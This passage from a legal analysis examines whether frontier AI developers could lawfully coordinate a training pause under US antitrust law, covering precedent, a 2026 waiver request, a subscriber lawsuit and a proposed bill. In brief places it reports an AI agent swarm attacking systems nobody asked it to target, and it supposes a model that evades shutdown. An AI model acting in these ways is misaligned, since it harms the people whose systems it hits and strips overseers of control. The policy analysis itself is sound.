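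#### Less restrictive alternatives

The hardest legal step may be the finding the Attorney General would have to make before approving a complete halt, that nothing less restrictive could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Less restrictive options include sharing safety tests, delaying the release of finished models, and stopping only training runs above a certain size. Each company could also pause without an agreement.

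The best answer to that last suggestion is that no company pauses alone because it might lose ground to its rivals. But the Attorney General would need evidence for this. A halt with a fixed end date and a precise limit on training would be easier to defend than an open-ended promise to slow down.

#### Who would have to act

The developers could not start this process themselves. The President would have to make the finding, and a Senate-confirmed official, perhaps the Secretary of Commerce or Homeland Security, would have to sponsor the agreement. The Attorney General would have to let the talks begin and later make the written finding, so a halt would need at least two willing officials besides the President. The FTC would advise but could not veto the agreement.

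The sponsor might save time by using FEMA's existing rules, *Voluntary Agreements Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Energy Department's newer rules apply only to nuclear companies. If the executives had already agreed informally to a halt, later approval would not protect that earlier agreement.

Active supervision would then require officials who could tell whether a company had stopped training. A FEMA official can count masks leaving a factory, but to check a training halt, the sponsor would need access to data centers or computing records, and staff who could distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work on existing models. If the sponsor relied on the companies' own assurances, a plaintiff could argue that nobody had actively supervised the agreement and that the defense therefore failed.

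Even with full approval, the developers would still be exposed to claims under foreign competition law, and probably under state consumer protection laws. They might also owe data center owners money for computing power they had reserved but no longer needed, unless a court accepted that there was an emergency. Section 708 only protects companies that choose to cooperate. It cannot force a fourth developer to join, and the first three might refuse to stop while the fourth kept training.

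## Would an agreed training halt break antitrust law today?

If frontier developers agreed to a training halt without approval under section 708, ordinary antitrust law would apply, and their legal risk would depend on the terms of the halt. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett set out a detailed proposal in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). The legal researcher Nicholas Felstead compared four versions of it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) and found that some carry almost no antitrust risk and others carry a good deal.

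### The coordinated pausing scheme

Under this scheme, a failed safety test starts the pause. It has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models, including deployment and publication.
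4. During the pause, researchers analyze the dangerous capability and developers put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Suppose three developers, Cedar, Maple and Oak, adopt the scheme. Cedar finds that its new model can break into a power grid's control systems, and stops training it. Maple and Oak then stop work on similar models, even if those models have passed every test.

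Cedar makes an ordinary business decision when it shelves its own dangerous model. The antitrust problem begins with the third step, when Maple gives up a product because a rival's model failed a test. The scheme affects fewer models than a general training halt, but it can also keep finished models off the market.

### From voluntary pauses to a signed agreement

In the loosest version, Cedar pauses, and Maple and Oak face public pressure to do the same, but no company promises anything. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Felstead sees little risk if each company really decides alone, even if Maple expects Oak to pause too. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), which Felstead cites, the Supreme Court held that a complaint about telephone companies' parallel behavior also needed facts suggesting that they had agreed on it.

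An agreement doesn't have to be in writing. If Cedar's chief executive phones Maple's and offers to stay paused for as long as Maple does, and Maple stops training the next day, a jury could find an agreement. A published warning about the dangerous capability would be weaker evidence, because Cedar has a good reason to publish it whether or not anyone else pauses. Public statements such as "we will pause if the others do" are harder to classify. The subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 built their complaint on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They do not object to companies slowing down individually, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026).

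At the other extreme, the developers sign a contract to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause until the models meet the thresholds. This is plainly an agreement, and Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would call it an output restriction and hold it illegal per se. In a criminal case, the agreement itself is the offense, so prosecutors would not have to show that anyone had carried it out.

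In a third version, each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, which tests all their models. Each promises to pause training if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. The developers sign nothing with each other, but that may not protect them much. Courts can find an agreement among rivals who deal only with a common partner, if each joined on the understanding that the others would too. Here the contracts themselves link the companies, because one developer's failed test obliges the others to pause.

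Felstead thinks the developers could still plausibly argue for the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and the tests were objective. They could reduce the risk further by dropping the promise to pause when another developer fails. Each company would then be buying a safety inspection and acting on its own results. But Maple could keep training while Cedar was paused, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

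In the last version, a law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that obey it are not conspiring, so Felstead sees no antitrust violation. Informal encouragement from officials would not be enough, just as it did not protect the oil companies in *Socony*.

OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Keeping this promise might involve an agreement rather than just a voluntary pause. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to assist it, and the charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise could raise antitrust issues, but notes that the charter is vague about what would trigger it.

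### Output limits and college football

The main authority for treating a halt as illegal per se is the U.S. Supreme Court's *NCAA v. Board of Regents of Univ. of Okla.* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which regulates college sports, had limited the number of football games on television, saying it wanted to protect ticket sales at games that weren't televised. No college could appear more than six times in two years or sell its games outside the NCAA's plan. When a group of colleges negotiated a more generous deal with NBC, the NCAA threatened to discipline any member that took part. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

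The Court wrote that agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output are ordinarily illegal per se, because they are so likely to harm competition. It applied the rule of reason anyway, because some restraints among competitors in college football were "essential if the product is to be available at all". Colleges must agree on the size of the field, for example, and rules requiring players to attend class help make college football different from the professional game.

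The NCAA still lost. The trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games without the plan and that the plan raised the price networks paid. The NCAA therefore had a heavy burden to show that the plan helped competition in some other way, which it failed to do. The Supreme Court added that good motives do not make an anticompetitive practice lawful.

A training halt looks more like the television limits than like a rule about the size of the field, because developers build models separately and don't need each other's consent to sell them. A delay in training eventually delays what customers can buy, and Felstead counts limits on development as output restrictions. A court might still consider an argument from developers that training isn't output, since customers buy access to finished models and those would stay on sale.

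One passage in the opinion is more useful to the developers. The Court observed that a college adopting the NCAA's amateur rules alone might soon be unable to compete on the field, so only a mutual agreement could preserve college football's character. A developer could likewise argue that it would fall behind if it paused alone. But the colleges' rules created something that fans wanted to watch. To use this argument, developers would have to show that a halt leads to products that customers could not otherwise get, not just that each company is afraid to stop first.

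### Safety as a reason to limit competition

If the developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they would next have to justify the halt. The obvious justification is safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that a court would not accept it.

The society had about 69,000 members, including some 12,000 consulting engineers who worked on projects such as bridges and office buildings. Its ethics code barred them from giving prospective clients price information that could be used to compare engineers. When the government sued in 1972, the society argued that engineers who had to underbid each other would do inferior work and endanger the public.

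The trial court rejected this defense without deciding whether price competition really led to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to decide. Even under the rule of reason, a court doesn't ask whether competition is good in a particular industry, because Congress settled that question when it passed the Sherman Act. The Court called the society's argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It pointed out that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if badly made, so an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the statute.

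Developers could therefore bring strong evidence that their next models were dangerous and still lose, because the judge might never consider it.

#### Is frontier AI different?

The best reply is that frontier AI endangers people who have no say in the transaction. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by tests, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. The Court's reasoning in *Professional Engineers* depends partly on buyers being able to choose a safer product when sellers compete. But a bank that subscribes to an AI model has little reason to pay extra to stop that model from helping someone else attack a power grid.

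But a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, and the Court mentioned harm to the public at large. The developers would have to rely on the scale of the danger, and the Court did not say that a large enough danger would change the result. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

Two other passages in the case are slightly more favorable to a halt. In a footnote, the Court noted that judges had upheld some marketing restraints related to product safety, provided they were reasonably connected to protecting the public from harm or the seller from liability, and had no anticompetitive effect. A training halt would be hard to reconcile with the last condition. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, also wanted to leave open whether the rule of reason could consider benefits other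 than competition when applied to the professions. But only two of the eight participating justices joined that opinion, and it concerned professions with a long history of regulating themselves, which AI companies don't have.

The Court said that arguments for limiting competition in a particular industry belong in Congress, which had already granted exemptions to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others. In *Professional Engineers*, even the government accepted that the engineers could still try to influence government action. Developers can jointly ask Congress to require a halt, but that does not entitle them to begin one together while they wait.

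### How developers might get a rule-of-reason hearing

Developers would have a better chance if the pause were a small part of a larger joint project. *Professional Engineers* discusses an English case from 1711 in which a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer for a limited time in the area the bakery served. The promise reduced competition, but it also made the business worth buying. Lawyers call this kind of restraint "ancillary" because it supports a legitimate deal. A "naked" restraint limits competition without supporting such a deal.

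Suppose Cedar, Maple and Oak set up a joint laboratory to find out why Cedar's model learned to attack power grids and develop a fix all three can use. They agree not to train similar models for six weeks while the laboratory works. This agreement is much easier to defend than a bare promise to stop training. A judge would still ask why the laboratory couldn't do its work while Maple kept training. The companies would have an answer if they needed the same researchers and computers for both jobs. They would probably struggle to justify pausing all training for a year to solve a problem in one type of model.

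#### Joint research and common standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal statute for joint research, requires courts to apply the rule of reason when companies make or carry out a contract for a qualifying joint venture. Such a venture can include testing models and exchanging research results. The Cedar, Maple and Oak laboratory could probably qualify, but the pause might not, because the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a participant's products. Felstead reads this exclusion as a bar to output restrictions and concludes that the act may not cover development pauses.

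The exclusion mentions supplying products but not training them, so developers have a little room to argue that a pause limited to training falls outside it. They would still have to show that stopping research is part of a research venture. The Alaga and Schuett scheme also pauses deployment, and that part fits the exclusion closely.

The same act guarantees the rule of reason to organizations that develop technical standards. Felstead raises the possibility that a shared auditor could count as one. The auditor could, for example, publish a test of whether a model can attack a power grid, along with a passing score. The protection covers a standards organization's work in developing standards, so it might not cover developers who then stopped training because of the auditor's verdict. A standard for building a safe model is also easier to defend than one that requires every company to stop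 building.

#### The argument that courts have never seen a halt before

Courts are usually reluctant to declare a practice illegal per se before they have some experience with it. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *NCAA* brief that the per se rule didn't fit because courts had little experience with the arrangements at issue and the colleges had a legitimate cooperative relationship. Felstead also cites *NCAA* for the idea that judicial inexperience can be a reason to avoid the per se rule.

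The Court, however, said its decision was not based on inexperience with the practice. In a footnote, it acknowledged that inexperience is a reason not to extend per se rules to new practices, but added that limits on price and output are generally suspect enough to condemn without studying the industry. Developers would therefore do better to argue that they have a real joint project than to argue that their halt is new.

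The Justice Department's brief also described a middle option, in which a court applies a shortened version of the rule of reason, often called a "quick look". If an agreement obviously restricts output, the companies must offer a competitive justification before any full study of the market. A judge who hesitated to call a halt illegal per se might choose this approach, and the developers would then have to justify the halt on competitive grounds almost immediately.

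#### What could count in a halt's favor

Antitrust specialists disagree about how far the rule of reason allows competitors to agree on safety measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from unnamed experts on whether an agreed slowdown in releasing new AI capabilities should count as ordinary safety cooperation. Most thought existing law could handle the question, often with guidance from the antitrust agencies. One objected that this would mean weighing lost competition against safety, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids.

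The objection is serious, so the developers would need to show a benefit to competition. They might show that hospitals refuse to buy models with a known flaw, and that a short joint pause would let all three companies fix it and sell more models sooner, increasing output over time. This argument could work for a specific defect that worries customers, but it would be much harder to make for a general halt, because supporters of a halt want fewer powerful models for a while even if customers are eager to buy them.

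A general halt would therefore probably fail whichever test a court used, and the court might well use the per se rule. A brief pause within a genuine joint safety project has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason instead, and some chance of being upheld.

### The features that make a halt work also prove the agreement

Developers might try to lower their antitrust risk by keeping the arrangement loose. But a halt needs measures to prevent cheating, because each company has a strong incentive to keep training secretly, which could let it overtake the others. Felstead points out that these measures would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

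| Feature | What it does for the halt | How a plaintiff could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Tells each developer that the others intend to stop | Shows that they agreed, and on what terms |
| Notice of failed tests | Tells the others when to pause | Connects one company's pause to a rival's message |
| Verification | Shows whether a company has really stopped | Shows that the companies were checking on each other |
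| Penalties for cheating | Make it costly to restart early | Suggest that no company was free to decide for itself |

If the developers removed the penalties, replaced private notices with public ones and let each company decide when to resume, the halt would look more like a series of separate decisions, but it would also be less likely to last. Maple's board might accept a six-month delay if it could check that Oak had stopped too, but a press release from Oak would not be enough.

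The oil companies also keep detailed records, which they need to establish the section 252 defense. If AI developers had no similar defense, their records would mainly help whoever brought an antitrust case against them.

### Does antitrust fear actually stop developers from cooperating?

Even a halt that a court would eventually uphold could be expensive to defend. Felstead writes that a company's top lawyer would have to decide whether to risk years of litigation and further class actions. A cautious lawyer who remembers *Hunt v. Mobil* might advise against an agreement even if it is probably legal.

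The most specific evidence of this comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its director, Chris Meserole, testified about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. American developers say that Chinese companies have done this to their models on a large scale. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all.

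This is fairly good evidence, because the developers all have a commercial interest in stopping distillation, so rivalry doesn't easily explain why they would avoid the subject. But the forum's members would benefit from more legal protection, which gives them a reason to emphasize the obstacle.

The Just Security article also reports that employees of leading developers often say privately that company lawyers' antitrust concerns are a central reason they don't cooperate more. Outsiders can't check those conversations, and its authors helped develop a bill that would protect such cooperation. But the Justice Department and the FTC found a similar problem in 2014, when some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because they had been advised that it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies thought antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing, which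 suggests that those companies overestimated the legal risk.

AI developers still cooperate in some ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share some information. Felstead thinks joint testing and incident reports are unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

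#### Other reasons not to stop

All of this evidence concerns sharing information and testing models. Developers have much more to lose from a halt, and competition alone could explain why they haven't agreed to one. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause certain training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead says this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow.

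Huamani reports that senior employees at several leading developers described a similar problem in a July 2026 statement, citing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Just Security also acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

The two explanations are compatible, because an agreement could relieve some of that pressure but antitrust law makes an agreement risky. If legal risk is the main obstacle, developers should be ready to sign once someone removes it, whereas if competition is the main obstacle, they would still have to agree on who stops, for how long and how to catch cheating. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an antitrust waiver, which suggests that legal risk doesn't deter every developer equally.

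Critics suspect that the companies want an antitrust exemption for selfish reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep challengers out. A halt could serve that purpose if it also bound newcomers, or if it let the leaders save money on training without losing their positions.

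These suspicions are a reason to be careful about granting protection, but they don't show that the fear of lawsuits is fake. Antitrust law should deter companies that want to collude at least as much as companies that want to be safe. There is reasonably good evidence that it deters developers from sharing information. It is much less certain that it has prevented a halt, because developers have strong commercial reasons to keep training even when their lawyers don't object to stopping.

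## The 2026 request for an antitrust waiver and the lawsuit that followed

By mid-2026, some frontier developers had publicly said they would slow down if their rivals did. In June, Anthropic said it would expect to pause if other developers verifiably paused too. According to the legal site Lawfare, the company has also said that a credible pause must "specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". In July, senior employees of several developers published their statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. By late September, Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for an antitrust waiver, and four customers of the developers had sued.

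### What Amodei asked for

That chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on September 12. He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that, since about that summer, AI had been speeding up its own development by helping to build the next generation of models. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

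He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives independent evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The antitrust problem comes from the agreement among companies. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' talks "or at least" enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the essay as quoted in Huamani.

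This is much less than permission to halt training. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), he also discussed a full pause, which governments might agree on among themselves, but he thought it would be the hardest of his proposals to carry out. If governments ordered a pause, companies that obeyed would not need a waiver.

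A waiver for conversations might not cover what companies do afterward. Suppose two developers discuss how long it takes to check a model for hidden flaws, and agree that each will wait two months before training the next one. The waiver would protect the discussion, but a plaintiff would sue over the delay. Oil companies have a similar problem when governments release oil stocks, because their Voluntary Agreement lets them discuss the release but gives them little protection if they organize deliveries together.

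It is also unclear who could issue the waiver. The Justice Department could write a letter saying it did not intend to sue, as it did for the oil companies in 1971, but customers could still go to court. An exemption that stopped private lawsuits would have to come from Congress. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is the President's closest existing power, but it offers only a defense, and its rules on federal attendance at meetings would not suit Amodei's idea that the government could stay out of them.

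### How the rivals replied

Huamani reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them. Altman later wrote that by pacing he meant AI progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs. He thought pacing was well worth it. He also called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too.

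Altman disagreed with Amodei about the waiver. In a statement that Stan dates to two days after the essay, he welcomed a federal framework of safety requirements but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He seems to have meant confidence that developers were working safely, which a company can provide without limiting its speed. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Lehane's remark, as Stan reports it, did not mention SpaceXAI.

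### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal district court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paid US subscriber to those services.

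They claim that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly. They are asking for a jury trial, three times their losses, and a court order (an injunction) that could forbid the companies to carry out the alleged agreement.

The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The plaintiffs also say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, but they do object to the companies going ahead without one. They point out that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has ordered a slowdown.

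This approach fits *Socony*, in which informal encouragement from officials did not excuse the defendants, and *Professional Engineers*, under which the subscribers would gain nothing by arguing that AI is safe. If the judge treats the alleged agreement as an output restriction, the companies might not be allowed to justify it at all.

#### Using public statements as evidence

According to Stan, all the plaintiffs' facts come from press reports and public statements by named executives. The plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, although plaintiffs in price-fixing cases often have to look for secret emails or meetings. They describe an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The table shows how the plaintiffs use the main statements and how the companies could answer.

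| Public statement | How the plaintiffs use it | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | It was an offer to slow down together | He proposed that companies work out limits later, with government support |
| The replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis | They accepted the offer | They agreed with an opinion and committed to no particular limit |
| Amodei's request for a waiver | The companies knew that they were coordinating and that it might be illegal | People who ask for permission may not have started yet |
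| Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption | The companies intended to go ahead anyway | A company can do safety work on its own without permission |
| Lehane's remark about existing talks | The companies were already working together | They may have discussed testing or security rather than speed |

Requesting a waiver puts careful companies in a difficult position. Amodei raised the antitrust problem openly, and the plaintiffs now cite this as evidence that he knew about it. They would have less to quote from a company that had kept quiet about the law. The oil companies of 1971 also asked for the government's assurance, but they did not let their agreement take effect until they had it.

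*Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also allege the coordination began months before the essay. An earlier start would help them by making the replies of September 12 look like part of an existing plan and by lengthening the period in which subscribers could have lost something. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) mentions an alleged working group dating from July, but ChatGPT wrote that analysis, so it is weak evidence of what the plaintiffs allege.

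### How the companies could defend themselves

The companies had not commented when Huamani reported on the lawsuit the day after the plaintiffs filed it. It is unclear which defenses they have since raised in court, or whether the judge has ruled on any of them. The obvious defenses are that the companies made no agreement, that nobody has slowed down yet, that subscribers have lost nothing measurable, and that the law protects public speech and requests to the government.

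#### Whether there was an agreement

The companies will probably argue first that the plaintiffs fail the *Twombly* test because they describe similar statements by rivals but no agreement between them. The judge assumes at this stage that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so most of the argument will be about what the public statements mean.

Amodei and Altman both said that development should be slower, but neither named a speed, a start date or a penalty for going too fast. Their most definite matching promises concern outside evaluators. Anthropic made its promise without asking for anything in return, and letting an evaluator into the building doesn't limit what a company trains. Amodei describes the evaluators as the way to verify any pacing commitments, so they could become more important if the companies later agreed on a limit.

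Lehane's remark is better evidence for the plaintiffs than the essay and the replies, because it shows that three of the companies were in contact, though not what they discussed. They could have spent those weeks comparing safety tests, which Felstead thinks is unlikely to raise serious antitrust problems. SpaceXAI has the best chance of getting out of the case early, since Lehane apparently did not name it as part of the talks.

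If the judge lets the case continue, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' emails and notes from the talks. These might prove an agreement on speed or show that nobody discussed one. Either way, the companies would face a long and expensive case, as the defendants in *Hunt v. Mobil* did before they won.

#### Whether anyone has slowed down

The companies could also argue that no slowdown has happened yet, and it would seem strange to hold a company liable for one that hadn't begun. On November 5, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before.

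But the agreement itself is the violation, whether or not the companies carried it out. The plaintiffs also object to progress that is "slower than competition would otherwise produce", even if it is faster than last year's. A company that doubled its pace might have tripled it without the agreement. Altman describes pacing in very similar terms, as progress slower than it could otherwise be, so OpenAI's lawyers may have to explain the difference.

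#### What the subscribers lost

To recover money, the plaintiffs have to show that the agreement cost them something. They say it gives subscribers less for their money. That loss will be hard to measure when the harm is getting a better model in March instead of January. The Hunt brothers could count the barrels of oil they said the other companies owed them.

Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month, and an agreement delays a better model by two months. If the delay made the service worth $1 a month less to each of them, they lost $20 million in total, and the court would triple that to $60 million. The plaintiffs would have to prove the $1. An economist would need to estimate which models the companies would have released without the agreement, and when, and how much more subscribers would have valued them. The subscription price would be little help, because it might well have been $20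 with either model.

The plaintiffs also sued so soon after the essay that any slowdown beginning on September 12 could hardly have affected a product by then. This seriously weakens their claim for damages. It matters less for their request for an injunction, because a court can issue one to prevent a threatened loss. An injunction may be the greater risk to the companies, since a broad one could stop them from discussing pacing at all.

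#### Speech and requests to the government

Competitors have a right to lobby the government together, so Amodei's requests for regulation and a waiver can't be illegal in themselves, and the plaintiffs accept this. But that right doesn't cover starting a slowdown early, and a court might let a jury hear the requests as evidence that the companies had already made an agreement.

The companies could add that the lawsuit threatens ordinary public debate. If Musk can be sued for publicly agreeing with a rival's warning, executives may say nothing about the dangers of their own products. The plaintiffs could reply that an agreement between competitors doesn't become lawful because they make it on social media. The court may not have to settle this if it decides that the statements were too vague to form an agreement.

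### What officials said

Earlier in the year, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, had shown some openness to cooperation between AI companies. He spoke at a conference in April, shortly after Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying of their models. According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Assefi declined to discuss that case but said the department monitored such work. He was open to "creative solutions" as long as the department could still crack down on unlawful collaboration. He also wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space", and cooperation against Chinese copying fits that aim much better than an agreed slowdown.

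President Trump rejected a slowdown within two days of Amodei's essay. He told reporters at his Doonbeg resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He sees AI as a contest with China and wants little regulation, and his allies dismiss the safety concerns as overblown or self-serving (Garekar, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026). Trump has also called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" (Huamani).

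Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was the first official to address the antitrust request, on September 15. He said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). In his view, the regulations would be barriers to entry that protect established companies from challengers, and an exemption would add to the problem by letting those companies cooperate.

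Ferguson didn't name Anthropic. He said he was giving his personal opinion and that the President would set AI policy. Ferguson's doubts alone could not block a section 708 agreement, but Trump is unlikely to start the process, given his public position.

Congress could pass an exemption without the FTC's support, but Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has ruled out voting for one. He told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let the most powerful companies in history work together outside the antitrust laws, because they could collude and stifle competition. His objection would apply even if the companies wanted no new regulation, whereas Ferguson was most worried about companies seeking both an exemption and new regulation.

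The Trump administration made its "moat-digging" remark in October. By then, according to Law360, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would let them slow development together. That goes well beyond the waiver proposed in Amodei's essay, which was narrow and covered conversations. Either the companies had begun asking for more, or people in Washington understood the request more broadly than he had written it. A broad exemption would be more useful for a slowdown, but it would also give the companies more room to abuse it.

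The administration's criticisms are hard to reconcile. Trump asked why AI leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Ferguson thought regulation would protect them. Both could be partly right if strict rules hurt every developer but hurt new ones most. But a company that expected strict rules to bankrupt it would be unlikely to ask for them to keep out competitors.

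### The reply to the "moat" accusation

Amodei had answered a similar accusation in August, before he asked for the waiver. Critics said Anthropic wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. Amodei replied that the effect of rules depends on what they require, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down while helping smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

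The newsletter The Code reproduced Amodei's examples. Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI safety law that he said exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also favored federal testing that would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. His last example was a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which appears to be the July petition. He understood it to mean that developers would slow only the very best models, and that companies that were catching up could continue. He added that this was at least how Anthropic would prefer to do it.

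This is a good answer to the claim that pacing would keep challengers out. If Anthropic and OpenAI slow down while a smaller company trains at full speed, the smaller company gets closer to them. It is a weaker answer to Hawley, because customers who want the best model would still have to wait for it. And once a challenger caught up, it would presumably face the same limits, under rules its rivals had written.

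Aidan Gomez raised that last problem soon after Amodei published the essay. Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the larger developers. He objected that a few powerful companies from one country would decide how fast the technology should advance, and said the rules should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has a business reason to resist his rivals' plans, but he objected even though Amodei says pacing would help smaller developers like Cohere.

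## Proposed protections for AI safety cooperation

Eight weeks before the *Buist* lawsuit, two senators introduced a bill that would protect developers who agree to delay training. The bill goes further than the waiver Amodei later requested, which was for safety conversations. Other proposals would rely on the antitrust agencies, amend older statutes, or have the government order a halt so that companies don't need to agree on one.

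### The July 2026 bill

Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with two House members, one from each party, according to Just Security. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would protect companies that:

- exchange information or assistance, such as software, data or staff, relating to a "covered artificial intelligence security risk";
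- agree to delay or limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI in order to reduce such risks.

Because the second item mentions training, the bill would cover a training halt as well as the sharing of information.

The covered risks are that AI might:

- fall into the hands of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or be developed by them, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
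- substantially help someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health and safety;
- substantially reduce people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down;
- improve itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

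The list omits mass unemployment, so a halt meant only to save jobs would not be protected. It does include loss of human control, although the fear of such a loss might not count as a "direct threat" under the Defense Production Act.

#### What the companies would have to prove

The bill's "antitrust exemption" would work as a defense. A company would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. No more than an "insubstantial part" of the action could serve any other purpose.

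Suppose Cedar's new model starts evading attempts to shut it down, and Cedar, Maple and Oak agree to stop training for six months. Maple's finance chief writes in an email that the halt will save Maple $2 billion. A plaintiff would quote the email as proof of a second purpose. Maple could answer that the saving was a result of the halt, not a reason for it. Nearly every halt would save money on training, so a court would have to decide how much a welcome side effect matters. Oil companies have an easier task because section 252 requires their opponent to prove a bad purpose.

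Cedar might also lose its defense because of Maple's motive. One part of the bill is about the purpose of the agreement and another is about each company's own actions, so applying them could lead to different results.

A company that receives information from a rival must use it for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. If Maple learned from Cedar how a model had evaded shutdown, it could use that to test its own models but would need to keep the details from staff who might use them to win over Cedar's customers.

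#### A gap in the exclusions

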